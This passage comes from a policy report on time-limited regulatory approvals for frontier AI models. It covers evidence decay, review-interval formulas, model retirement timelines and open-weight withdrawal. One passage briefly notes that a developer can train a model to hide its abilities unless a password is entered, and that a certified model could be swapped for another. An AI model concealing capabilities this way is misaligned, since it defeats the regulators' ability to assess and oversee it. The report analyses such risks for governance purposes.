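| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request, instead of to everyone |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has given GPT-5.6 the green light for a broad launch |

The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI agreed to delay its launch because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is a guess about OpenAI's motives, though the timing fits.

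The action against Anthropic shows that the government is willing to intervene after a model's release. It was closer to a triggered review than to a renewal, because it came after the government began to believe it knew a way past Fable's safeguards. The government used export controls, which are separate from the voluntary reviews, so the case is weak evidence about whether it will re-examine a model it has cleared, such as GPT-5.6.

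The rules for these reviews might settle that question, but they are secret. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether a clearance has an end date or what would cause the government to reopen it. If clearances expire, companies that build products on the models can't plan for it.

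*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that some open models will not need a review. Review before release matters more for open-weight models because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace this system with public rules, and describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems. Under the Center's proposal, the president could restrict a model only temporarily, and any restriction would be subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn it. Because the time limit would apply to the restriction instead of the approval, a restricted model would return to the market if nobody acted, whereas an expiry date would take it off.

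### Deciding which product the approval covers

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval would work for AI, partly because the product is hard to define. The FDA approves a particular molecule, which stays the same for years afterwards. But companies throughout the supply chain can fine-tune an AI model or build new software around it, and each change may alter its risks. Conversely, a model trained from scratch may be so similar to an existing one that it hardly counts as new.

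The problem also affects the evidence available at renewal. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. If 40 companies have each modified a model, an incident at one of them may reveal little about the other 39.

An expiry date makes the problem of definition easier in one respect, because the regulator doesn't have to decide when an old product became a new one. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an approved model six times in two years and also gives it a long-term memory. Without an expiry date, the regulator has to decide which of these changes, if any, was large enough to require a new approval. With one, it can review whatever the developer is offering when the approval expires.

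The reviewer still has to know that the model it tests is the one customers use. A company could get one model certified and then offer another, which Salvador considers a serious unsolved problem. A developer can also train a model to hide its abilities unless the user enters a password. Salvador suggests technical checks on the training data and computing power, and identification numbers like those the FDA requires for medical devices. It isn't clear how well such numbers would work against a company determined to cheat.

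Carpenter and Ezell's other main doubt is about measuring risk. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, and they have decades of data on how often this happens. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophic harm from AI, and there may be harms that no one has thought of yet.

This is a good reason to be modest about any approval, and a reason to limit how long it lasts. A regulator that is unsure in 2027 should at least have to reconsider in 2029, with two more years of evidence. Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn. American drug law, for example, began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and in 1962 the law began to require proof that a drug works. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that learning from experience is a poor strategy if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

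### Licensing companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, which would avoid much of the difficulty. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. The paper estimates that five to ten companies in the United States are working at the frontier. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly.

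Their main objection to rules based on models is that the usual threshold, the amount of computation used in training, is becoming less useful. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more time on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Training computation is also hard to measure. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the computation that other models used to produce training data. If models start to keep learning while people use them, it would also have to decide when training ends.

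A legislature could combine Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach with an expiry date by licensing each large developer for, say, two years, although they do not call for licences and leave open how strict the rules should be. The regulator would have only a few renewals to process, and could examine a company's old models, unreleased models and security together. It would not have to decide whether each update had created a new model.

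A company licence has two drawbacks. The regulator might renew it after checking the company's procedures without retesting any old models, as California's yearly reviews of safety frameworks already allow. Refusing a renewal would also take all of the company's products off the market at once. Few regulators would do that over a problem with one model, so the threat would not be very credible.

The regulator could avoid both drawbacks by listing the company's released models in the licence, with a retest date for each. It could then withdraw permission for one model without affecting the others. This fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, since they accept that a company-based system should include some rules for particular models.

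### Rights when a licence lapses

A company that loses its licence may go to court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American courts might treat approval rules for AI. They expect few problems with due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away liberty or property. But they advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins.

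The law should specify when a time-limited approval ends. It could state that a developer may offer the model until a given date and has no right to renewal. The developer would then have a weaker legal claim if the approval expired than if the regulator revoked it early.

In the United States, however, an expiry date might not take effect on time. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal licence for a continuing activity stays valid while the agency considers a renewal application that was complete and submitted on time. Unless Congress made an exception for AI, old models would therefore stay on the market past their expiry dates if the regulator was slow, as happened with pesticides in the EU. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI.

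The government could also abuse its power to renew approvals. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release, or favour a company in which the president's family had invested. If approvals lasted a year, an administration could make such demands of every developer every year.

Several commissioners would run the regulator that ControlAI proposes, with staggered terms and a roughly equal split between the two main parties. This structure would offer some protection, as would published reasons for each refusal and a quick appeal to a court. Without safeguards like these, a long approval that the regulator can revoke only for stated reasons might be safer than a short one.

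### The cost to smaller companies

Approval rules may favour large companies, which can afford specialist staff and have more experience with the regulator. Salvador rates this as a minor problem because certification would apply only to the largest training projects, and the government could subsidise small applicants.

That answer depends on keeping small companies below the threshold. Salvador cites a forecast that the cost of training a model as capable as one at the proposed threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. Lowering the threshold to keep covering models of that ability would require many small companies to get certificates, but leaving it unchanged could let dangerous models escape certification. Salvador calls this a serious problem and suggests lighter requirements for less risky models.

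Renewal would add to the cost because a company would have to pay for another review of a model that may be earning less. Suppose a review costs $500,000. A developer can easily justify this for a new model that brings in $50 million a year, but not for an old one that brings in $400,000. It would probably retire the old one, and customers who depended on it would have to switch. This would be a good result if the old model was risky and hardly anyone used it, but if it was harmless and ran a hospital's appointment system, the hospital would have to pay to replace it without making anyone safer.

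Reviews may get faster with practice. Salvador points out that the FDA's median time to review a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though it approved many more drugs. But 11 months would still be too long for a model that needed a new approval every year.

### Reviews that become routine

A company and its regulator may get so used to regular reviews that they stop looking hard for problems. The company might resubmit its previous documents with new dates, and the regulator might check only that none are missing. Too few AI approvals have been renewed to show how likely this is, but tests in finance have missed a serious risk. Carpenter and Ezell note that stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Running the same tests more often would not have revealed the danger.

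Salvador's plan contains a partial remedy, though it is meant for the first approval. The regulator would build its own collection of tests that developers have never seen, and would not tell developers which of their experiments it planned to repeat. It could do the same at each renewal, and set aside part of the review for dangers the previous review did not cover.

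## Ways to work out when an approval should end

Saparning doesn't specify how long a certificate should last, and the intervals already in use are mostly based on experience or workload. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask developers to justify how long a safety case stays valid. There are at least three ways to work this out. An authority can estimate how quickly evidence goes out of date, tie the approval to whatever each piece of evidence depends on, or weigh the cost of reviews against the harm they prevent.

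### Falling confidence

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, give each decision a confidence between 0 and 1, which measures how well the evidence supports it. This confidence resembles a standard of proof in court, and is not the probability that the model is safe. The authority sets the required level in advance, and sets it higher where a mistake could kill people.

If nobody collects new evidence, confidence falls as the model's surroundings change. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with an exponential curve:

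confidence after t months = c₀ × e^(−λt)

Here c₀ is the confidence on the day of approval and λ is the decay rate. If the approval should end when confidence reaches a threshold τ, it lasts

t = ln(c₀ ÷ τ) ÷ λ

In an invented example, confidence starts at 0.95 and the threshold is 0.80. The approval lasts 8.6 months if the decay rate is 0.02 a month, and 2.9 months if it is 0.06.

The answer depends heavily on λ, and Srivastava and Sah offer no measured rates for frontier models. They also warn that the exponential form is only illustrative, because real decay often comes in jumps. The answer also depends on the level to which confidence eventually falls. In the formula this is zero, but elsewhere they write that confidence falls to the level it would have with no evidence. If that level were 0.5 in the first example, the approval would last 20 months instead of 8.6.

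### Measuring how fast evidence ages

Medical researchers have measured how quickly advice goes out of date. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines in England, searched every week for evidence that might change its advice on COVID-19. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) recorded how long each of 1,182 recommendations lasted before NICE updated or withdrew it. The median was 739 days overall, 335 days for advice on drugs and 775 days for advice on other treatments.

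NICE changed or withdrew these recommendations at an average rate of about 0.15% a day, but the rate varied over time. At a constant rate, half would have been changed or withdrawn within about 450 days. It actually took 739 days. The share still in force then fell from a half to a quarter in six weeks, which suggests that NICE changed many of them together. An expiry date based on the average rate would have come more than nine months too early for the typical recommendation.

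An AI regulator could keep a similar record of safety claims, with the date of each test and the date someone showed that the claim no longer held. It would need many claims and several years of data, and would have to search as regularly as NICE did.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) estimated the rate for one AI agent in commercial use. It counted only changes in the agent's quality that could not be traced to the company's change log, since the company can always run new tests after its own updates. About five weeks after the last evaluation, the uncertainty about the agent's quality was as large as the biggest change observed after an update. But the 95% confidence interval for the five-week estimate was one to 21 weeks, so even a measured rate may not be enough to choose between testing monthly and testing twice a year.

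Another approach is to divide the safety margin by how fast the model is using it up. *The Verification Tax* (2026) does this for calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If the error is allowed to grow by 0.02 and drifts by 0.01 a month, a verification lasts two months. With other assumed rates, the paper estimates six months for content moderation and 17 hours for financial trading.

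An authority can measure the margin below a limit more easily than a level of confidence. In the earlier GPT-5 example, METR's first estimate was 42 minutes below the invented three-hour limit. The estimate then rose by about 15 minutes a month, so the margin would have lasted less than three months. METR attributes the rise mostly to new tasks and noise, so this rate would be a poor basis for setting the length of the next approval.

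Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, tested a similar rule in five simulated systems, over much shorter periods. A checker approves an action, such as new settings for a wireless network, but conditions change before the action takes effect. At a delay of eight simulation steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of correct approvals had become wrong by the time they were used. Under the rule, an approval expired when its age reached the safety margin divided by the recent rate of change, or a fixed maximum, whichever came first. This cut the share to between 0 and 1.8%. Part of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions, and a sudden change can still make an approval wrong before it expires, because the rule is based only on recent changes.

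### A separate expiry date for each piece of evidence

An approval usually depends on several claims, which may become outdated at different rates. A ranking of models can become outdated with the next release, while a finding about how far students trust AI may last much longer. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies of AI models and deliberately did not estimate a general decay rate. Iacono also found that in the median study, the newest model was 281 days old at publication. An authority should therefore measure the age of evidence from the test date, not the publication date.

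Srivastava (2026) proposes an "Evidence Validity Register" in *R-BED*, a framework for assessing AI systems. Each entry records a claim, the test that supports it, and the exact model, tools and safeguards used in the test. It also has a review date, a list of triggers for earlier reassessment and, optionally, a hard expiry date. An approval can't outlast the hard expiry date of any evidence it depends on.

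The company also records which parts of the system each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. If one of those parts changes, a table gives the default response:

| Dependence on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

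"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the current approval only until a set deadline, and can't support letting the system do more. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim becomes unresolved again.

Srivastava works through the example of a hypothetical customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The table below adds invented dates to that example. The authority approves the agent on 1 March 2027, and the company makes a major update to its model on 10 May.

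| Evidence | Dependence on the model | Hard expiry | Effect of the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test that the server blocks oversized refunds | Critical | 30 June 2027 | Invalid |
| Test that customers' data stays private | Relevant | 31 July 2027 | Retest |
| Drill of the monitoring system | Peripheral | 31 August 2027 | Review |
| Drill of how quickly the company detects a problem | None | 30 September 2027 | None |

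The first approval could last until 30 June at most. After the update, the claim about refunds is unresolved and the authority has to review the approval. Suppose the company repeats the first two tests by 24 May and someone confirms that the monitoring drill still counts. Both tests then have a new hard expiry of 24 November, and the authority can extend the approval to 31 August, when the drill expires. The company has repeated two tests instead of four, and knows that a new drill would extend the approval by another month.

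The register organises expiry dates but does not calculate them. As illustrative defaults, Srivastava suggests a maximum approval of 90 days for the most worrying systems and a year for the least. Nobody has tested whether the framework improves decisions. The framework also sets no limit on the number of small patches, each of which might have no effect by itself. It tracks only parts of the company's own system, so a new attack published elsewhere would matter only if somebody had listed it as a trigger.

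A company that uses another developer's model also has to find out when that model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recommends using a fixed model version where the provider allows it and recording which model answered each request. The company should start a new audit if the provider announces that it will retire the model, or if there is a change in the technical fingerprint that identifies the provider's system. The company behind an age check could have used such a notice to test the replacement before relying on it.

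If an approval ends after a major change, someone must decide which changes count as major. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that certificates lose their status automatically after a material change, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability must be to count.

### How aviation treats a changed context

Aircraft makers use software tools to check the software that flies the aircraft. If they want to rely on a tool's results without checking them separately, they have to qualify the tool under a standard called DO-330. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes what happens when a company wants to use a qualified tool again:

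| What has changed | What the company must do |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Nothing; the qualification still holds |
| Only the environment in which the tool operates | Show that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply; otherwise the qualification is void |
| The tool itself | Requalify it, after an analysis of which parts of the old qualification are still valid |

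If a company qualifies a tool on one operating system and then moves it to another, the company has to show that the move does not affect what the tool's results prove, even if the authority has found no fault. A small change can require requalification if it affects what the results prove.

An AI law could use the same default. If a developer gave an approved model access to a web browser, the approval would lapse for that use until the developer showed that its safety argument still held. The rule would make the EU code's exception for unchanged models harder to exploit, because the developer would need evidence that the model's surroundings had not changed either.

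The law would have to define those surroundings carefully. If they included every known attack method, approvals could lapse every week, but if they left attackers out, a model could keep its approval for years while people learned to get past its safeguards. DO-330 avoids this problem because people don't try to misuse code checkers to commit crimes. It also lets an unchanged tool in an unchanged environment keep its qualification indefinitely, so an AI regulator would want a final expiry date as well.

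Showing equivalence is also harder for AI. Aviation's methods assume that the same input gives the same output, and European aviation authorities acknowledge that these methods do not fit machine learning. Zietsman therefore applies the idea only to the documents that govern an AI system, such as its standing instructions, not to the system itself.

Frequent changes would make the rule burdensome. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a tool that checks programs for errors, each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification, which conflicts with rapid development. AI developers would face the same conflict.

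### How many tests a renewal needs

A retest can take many trials, even if the model passes all of them. If a model fails on a proportion p of attempts, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 trials. So if a model passes all 299, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%.

Srivastava also gives figures for other limits: 29 trials without a failure show that the rate is below 10%, and 2,995 show that it is below 0.1%. A single failure raises the total needed to support the 1% limit to 473 trials. Testers have to choose the limit beforehand, because otherwise they could pick the strictest one that the model happened to meet.

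If each trial cost a hypothetical $40 in computing and staff time, supporting one claim would cost about $12,000 at the 1% level and about $120,000 at the 0.1% level. A safety case with 15 claims at the 0.1% level would need about $1.8 million of testing at every renewal.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Trials without failures are better evidence about accidents than about determined misuse, because attackers choose the requests most likely to work and can keep trying. If a safeguard fails once in a thousand attempts, someone who makes 2,995 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

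Models held to stricter limits may also need checking more often. In *The Verification Tax*'s formula, halving the permitted calibration error halves the time a verification lasts and multiplies the data needed each month by 16. In the paper's medical example, the number of cases needed would rise from about 3,100 a month to 50,000.

### Weighing reviews against harm

Engineers have long had to decide how often to inspect equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. If a hospital's standby generator breaks, nobody finds out until the next test or power cut. A safety claim about an AI model can also fail unnoticed, when a new method makes it false but nobody has yet tried that method on the model.

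*Inspection Policies*, a chapter on the mathematics of maintenance, gives the standard calculation. Let C be the cost of a review, r the number of times a year that safety claims fail, h the harm per year while a failure goes unnoticed, and T the number of years between reviews.

1. There are 1/T reviews a year, so reviews cost C/T a year.
2. A failure is equally likely at any point between two reviews, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, T/2.
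3. Each failure therefore does harm worth hT/2. With r failures a year, the expected harm is rhT/2 a year.
4. The total is C/T + rhT/2. As T grows, the first part falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, so C/T² = rh/2.

Solving for T gives

T = √(2C ÷ (rh))

In an invented example, a review costs $2 million, safety claims fail once every five years (r = 0.2), and an unnoticed failure does $50 million of harm a year. The best interval is √(4 ÷ 10) = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. The chapter's exact equation, which does not use the halfway approximation, gives 7.4 months.

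| Interval | Reviews ($ million a year) | Expected harm ($ million a year) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 8.0 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 7.6 months | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 years | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |

If incident reports and other triggers catch three quarters of failures immediately, scheduled reviews have to find only the remaining quarter, so the rate r falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and the best interval doubles to about 15 months. Developers who monitor well therefore have a fair argument for longer approvals. But the failures that triggers miss may be the most harmful, such as a dangerous skill that only a criminal group has discovered. If those failures did four times as much harm, the best interval would return to 7.6 months.

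The formula also assumes that a review finds every failure. If each review had a 50% chance of finding a given failure, failures would last three times as long on average, and the best interval between reviews would shrink to 4.4 months. These figures hold only if each review is a new attempt rather than a repeat of the same test.

### When nobody knows the failure rate

No regulator knows r for a frontier model, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in estimating it. If the true rate is four times the estimate, the calculated interval is twice as long as it should be, and the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. An authority could therefore use a rough estimate, although an error by a factor of 100 would be serious because it would raise the total cost to about five times the minimum.

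Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 950 AI medical devices cleared in the United States. After one year, 96.6% had not been recalled, falling to 93.5% after three years and 91.8% after five. The rate of first recalls was therefore about 3.5% in the first year, 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

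*Inspection Policies* describes Keller's method for rates that change over time, which bases each interval on the current rate. With the device figures and constant costs, reviews should be about twice as frequent in the first year as in the fourth and fifth. This supports a short first approval followed by longer ones. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

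These figures have two limitations. First, a recall shows when somebody noticed a problem and acted, but r depends on when the problem began. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, the median recall came 458 days after approval, and some of those devices may have been faulty from the first day. Second, devices become less risky with age as manufacturers find and fix early faults, but general AI models could become riskier as attackers get better at misusing them. If so, reviews of a model should become more frequent as it ages, whereas under the EU code they become less frequent.

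If an authority lacks even a rough rate, it can plan for the worst case. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, the paper that set out Keller's method, includes a "minimax" schedule for when the probability of failure is unknown. This is the schedule whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Such a cautious schedule may require more reviews than the available reviewers can carry out.

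### Failures that happen together

Safety cases often rely on several safeguards not all failing at once. The formula for testing backup equipment in *Shock model*, teaching material from the Norwegian university NTNU, allows for shared causes of failure. Suppose a company tests its filters once a year and each fails unnoticed once every five years (again, invented figures). A single filter would be out of action 10% of the time, and two that failed independently would both be out 1.3% of the time. If one failure in ten disabled both, this would rise to 2.3%.

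More frequent testing helps less against shared causes. If the company tested every six months, the independent part of the risk would fall to a quarter, but the shared part would fall only to half and would then make up most of the risk. The single setting that caused the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms was a shared cause.

Srivastava's framework treats control failures as independent only if there is evidence that they are. If one control fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both would fail together 2% of the time if they were independent. Without that evidence, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%, and a cautious authority would use 10%. A shared cause could also make several pieces of evidence in the register unreliable on the same day, well before their separate expiry dates.

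Different models can share a weakness too. Suppose that 20 models each have a review every 7.6 months, and that one new attack works on all of them. If every review falls on the same date, the attack goes unnoticed for almost four months on average. If the authority staggers the dates evenly, it reviews a model every 11 or 12 days. This cuts the average delay to about six days without any extra scheduled reviews, provided that the first review after the attack appears tests for it and the authority shares the result with all 20 developers. The authority would then need enough staff for up to 20 triggered reviews at once.

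### Rare catastrophic harm

The inspection formula uses averages, which are a poor guide to very unlikely but enormous harm. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and could happen only while a failed safety claim went unnoticed. The table uses the same C and r as before and varies only the yearly chance of a catastrophe while the failure is unnoticed. All figures are invented.

| Yearly chance of a catastrophe while the failure is unnoticed | Average harm per year (h) | Best interval |
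| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | $1 million | 4.5 years |
| 0.1% | $100 million | 5.4 months |
| 1% | $1 billion | 1.7 months |

Nobody can measure this kind of probability well enough to choose between the rows. A developer or an opponent could justify almost any interval by picking a suitable number.

*Inspection Policies* offers an alternative for its standby generator that doesn't require estimating the harm from a disaster. It limits the probability that the generator is broken when the power fails, then chooses the longest inspection interval that meets that limit. An authority could set review dates for AI models the same way. If safety claims become false at a small rate r, and reviews are T apart, a claim is false and unnoticed for about rT/2 of the time. With r = 0.2 per year and reviews every 7.6 months, that is about 6%. To keep it below 1%, the authority would need a review every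 five weeks.

A full review every five weeks is probably impossible, since the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months. The authority would have to make failures less likely instead, for example by requiring a wider safety margin or limiting who can use the model. If neither was enough, it should refuse the approval. The method still needs an estimate of r, but r is easier to estimate than the probability of a catastrophe, because claims fail more often than catastrophes happen.

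For the most serious harms, Srivastava's framework adds a stress scenario that requires no probability estimate. The authority could ask the developer to assume that a safety claim fails the day after a review and that someone exploits the failure immediately. If the developer could not detect and contain the damage in time, a shorter approval would not help, because the harm would still occur before the next review.

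## What happens to a model when its approval ends

When an approval ends, a developer can switch off a hosted model, which runs only on the developer's own computers, but cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Developers already switch off hosted models regularly, mostly to free computing power and staff for newer ones. Their records show how long models stay in service and what users lose when one is shut down.

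### How long hosted models stay in service

The table covers nine models that customers could use through an API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. The dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, similar tables by OpenAI and Google Cloud, and Google's log of changes to its API. The end date for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies that log. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the table uses the date in the model's name as the release date, though the actual release may have come a few days later. OpenAI's three end dates had not yet passed in early December 2026.

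| Model | Released | End of service | Notice | Time in service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Same day | 1.8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days | 12.0 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days | 13.0 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 103 days | 15.8 months |
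| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | 16.1 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | 17.5 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | 19.8 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 60 days | 25.4 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | 29.3 months |

The median model lifespan is about 16 months. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) reports nearly the same median, 16.45 months, for 22 retirements at three providers. The longest lifespan was 40.3 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. Both medians exclude models with no retirement date yet, so the typical lifespan may be somewhat longer.

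A five- or ten-year approval would have outlasted every model in either count, so the only compulsory assessment would have been the one at release. With a two-year approval, two of the nine models in the table would have needed renewal.

With a one-year approval, seven of the nine would have needed a renewal, and two of those would have needed a second. A renewal would have given Claude Opus 4 32 more days of service, so Anthropic would probably have retired it a month early rather than go through a review. Anthropic's customers already expect about a year of service, because the company does not plan to retire Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, before 9 November 2027. A shorter approval would upset such plans.

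A product can last much longer than the model inside it. A face-recognition system with a five-year certificate could go through four models if each lasted 16 months. For such a product, a rule requiring a new assessment whenever the model changes would matter more than the certificate's expiry date.

Some models are now withdrawn before any practical review interval could end, so scheduled reviews would be of little use for them. Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on 13 October 2026. According to Releasebot, Google will send all requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks after the release.

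End dates also vary by service. Five weeks after Google stopped serving Gemini 3.7 Flash through one API, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed it as available on the company's platform for businesses. An authority that wanted to end a model's use would have to name every service that offers it.

### GPT-4o's two withdrawals

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back during the same launch. Some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

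On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had already given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and let users adjust their tone, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring GPT-4o would let the company focus on the models most people use.

Of every 100 million daily users, 0.1% is 100,000 people, and the percentage does not measure how much they relied on GPT-4o. Some users had campaigned to keep the model. VentureBeat reported that one observer saw the campaign as evidence of a problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they resisted its retirement.

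If that is right, an authority that withdrew a model for encouraging unhealthy attachment would get the angriest complaints from the people it most wanted to protect. It could not treat those complaints as evidence that the model was safe, but it could use them to learn what the replacements lacked, as OpenAI did.

The GPT-4o case is evidence only about the problems an end date causes, because OpenAI did not retire the model over a failed safety review. Those problems seem to depend heavily on timing. The first withdrawal gave users no time to adapt, but the final retirement came six months after GPT-5's launch, which gave users time to move and OpenAI time to improve the replacements. A company can reverse an unpopular withdrawal without much harm, but if an authority did so under pressure, developers would start to expect extensions, as pesticide manufacturers did.

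GPT-4o remained in use after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Other companies can run the August 2024 version through OpenAI's API until January 2027, 11 months after the removal.

### What a business has to replace

A business that builds software on a model has to change and retest that software when the model is retired. Before Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the automation software company Make warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using either model would fail after that date.

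Google often sends requests for an old model to its successor instead of rejecting them. The customer's product keeps working, but on a model the customer may never have tested. An authority should usually prefer rejection, because somebody will notice the resulting error. It could allow automatic replacement for customers who have tested the successor and agreed to the change.

The recommended replacement may not suit a business that relies on the old model. In *Model deprecations and replacements*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, the maker of an app built on Gemini 2.0 Flash described two options for replacing it. One newer model cost four times as much, and a cheaper one sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space.

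*Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* describes a Canadian family wellness app that had to process its data in Canada for legal or contractual reasons. The replacements for Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to run only in the United States, in the EU or on a worldwide service. Google planned to move the old model to its "Extended Lifecycle Access" stage in October 2026. According to Google Cloud, a newer model with processing in Canada arrived on 9 November. If the old model's approval had ended on 1 October, the business would have had to close the app for more than five weeks or send families' data abroad.

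A replacement can also make different decisions. Ku and Siddiqui compared several models' decisions to approve or decline the same 50 cases. Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models, recommends GPT-OSS 120B as a replacement for Llama 3.3 70B. Their decisions differed on 19 cases (38%). Llama approved 23 cases and GPT-OSS approved six.

Random variation can't explain this, since the models almost always gave the same decision when they got the same case three times. Part of the gap may come from the settings, because the newer model could write much longer answers. Ku and Siddiqui also paired the two models only after seeing the results, so 38% is not a general estimate of how much a replacement changes. But if a bank had to switch models because an approval had lapsed, it would need time to check whether it was now turning down good customers.

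### Losing the means to check old decisions

Ku and Siddiqui argue that retiring a model can make its past decisions impossible to test. A reviewer may want to know what a company recorded about a decision, what the decision was based on, and what the model would have done if the facts had been different. The reviewer can answer the first two questions from good records, but the third requires running the model, unless someone ran the right test while it was available.

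Suppose a bank used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess a loan application in October 2026, and the applicant complains in March 2027 that the model counted age against them. The bank still has the application and the model's answer. To test the complaint, a reviewer would submit the same application many times with a different age, but this is no longer possible because Anthropic retired the model on 30 November 2026. Testing its successor would show only how the successor treats age.

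The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. It does not require anyone to keep the model in working order, so the documents may outlast the model by more than eight years.

Ku and Siddiqui propose that companies save a package of evidence while the model still runs. The package would identify the model, its instructions and its tools, and include the raw results of tests planned in advance, such as changing an applicant's age. The company would also repeat identical requests to measure how often the model's answer changes by chance. As with the tests for a renewal, this takes many attempts, because even 157 identical answers in a row would show only that the true rate of change is below about 2.4%.

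The package can't cover questions that nobody thought of at the time, so somebody also has to keep the model. A developer can still do this after retiring it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access when it retires a model, but it has committed to preserving the weights long term and hopes to make past models available again.

A law on expiry dates could turn a promise to preserve a model into a legal duty. The developer would stop offering the model to the public but keep its weights, software and settings, and run it for an authorised reviewer. For high-risk uses, the duty could last ten years, to match the time the documents must be kept. The developer would have to protect the weights against theft throughout, especially if it had withdrawn the model because it was dangerous.

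Keeping old models would also help with re-estimates like METR's, which had to leave out some models that were no longer public.

### Open-weight models after withdrawal

In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew them soon afterwards, because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then other people had downloaded the weights, and they put copies back online. Microsoft had no way to disable the copies.

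An authority could still limit the use of such a model through its distributors, the companies that sell services based on it, and its licence terms.

Most people get open-weight models from a few large sites, especially Hugging Face. An authority could order a site to remove an expired model and block new uploads of the same files. This would stop many casual users by making the model harder to find. A determined person could still get it from a smaller site or from someone who already had it, and the block would miss a slightly modified copy because it would not match the original file.

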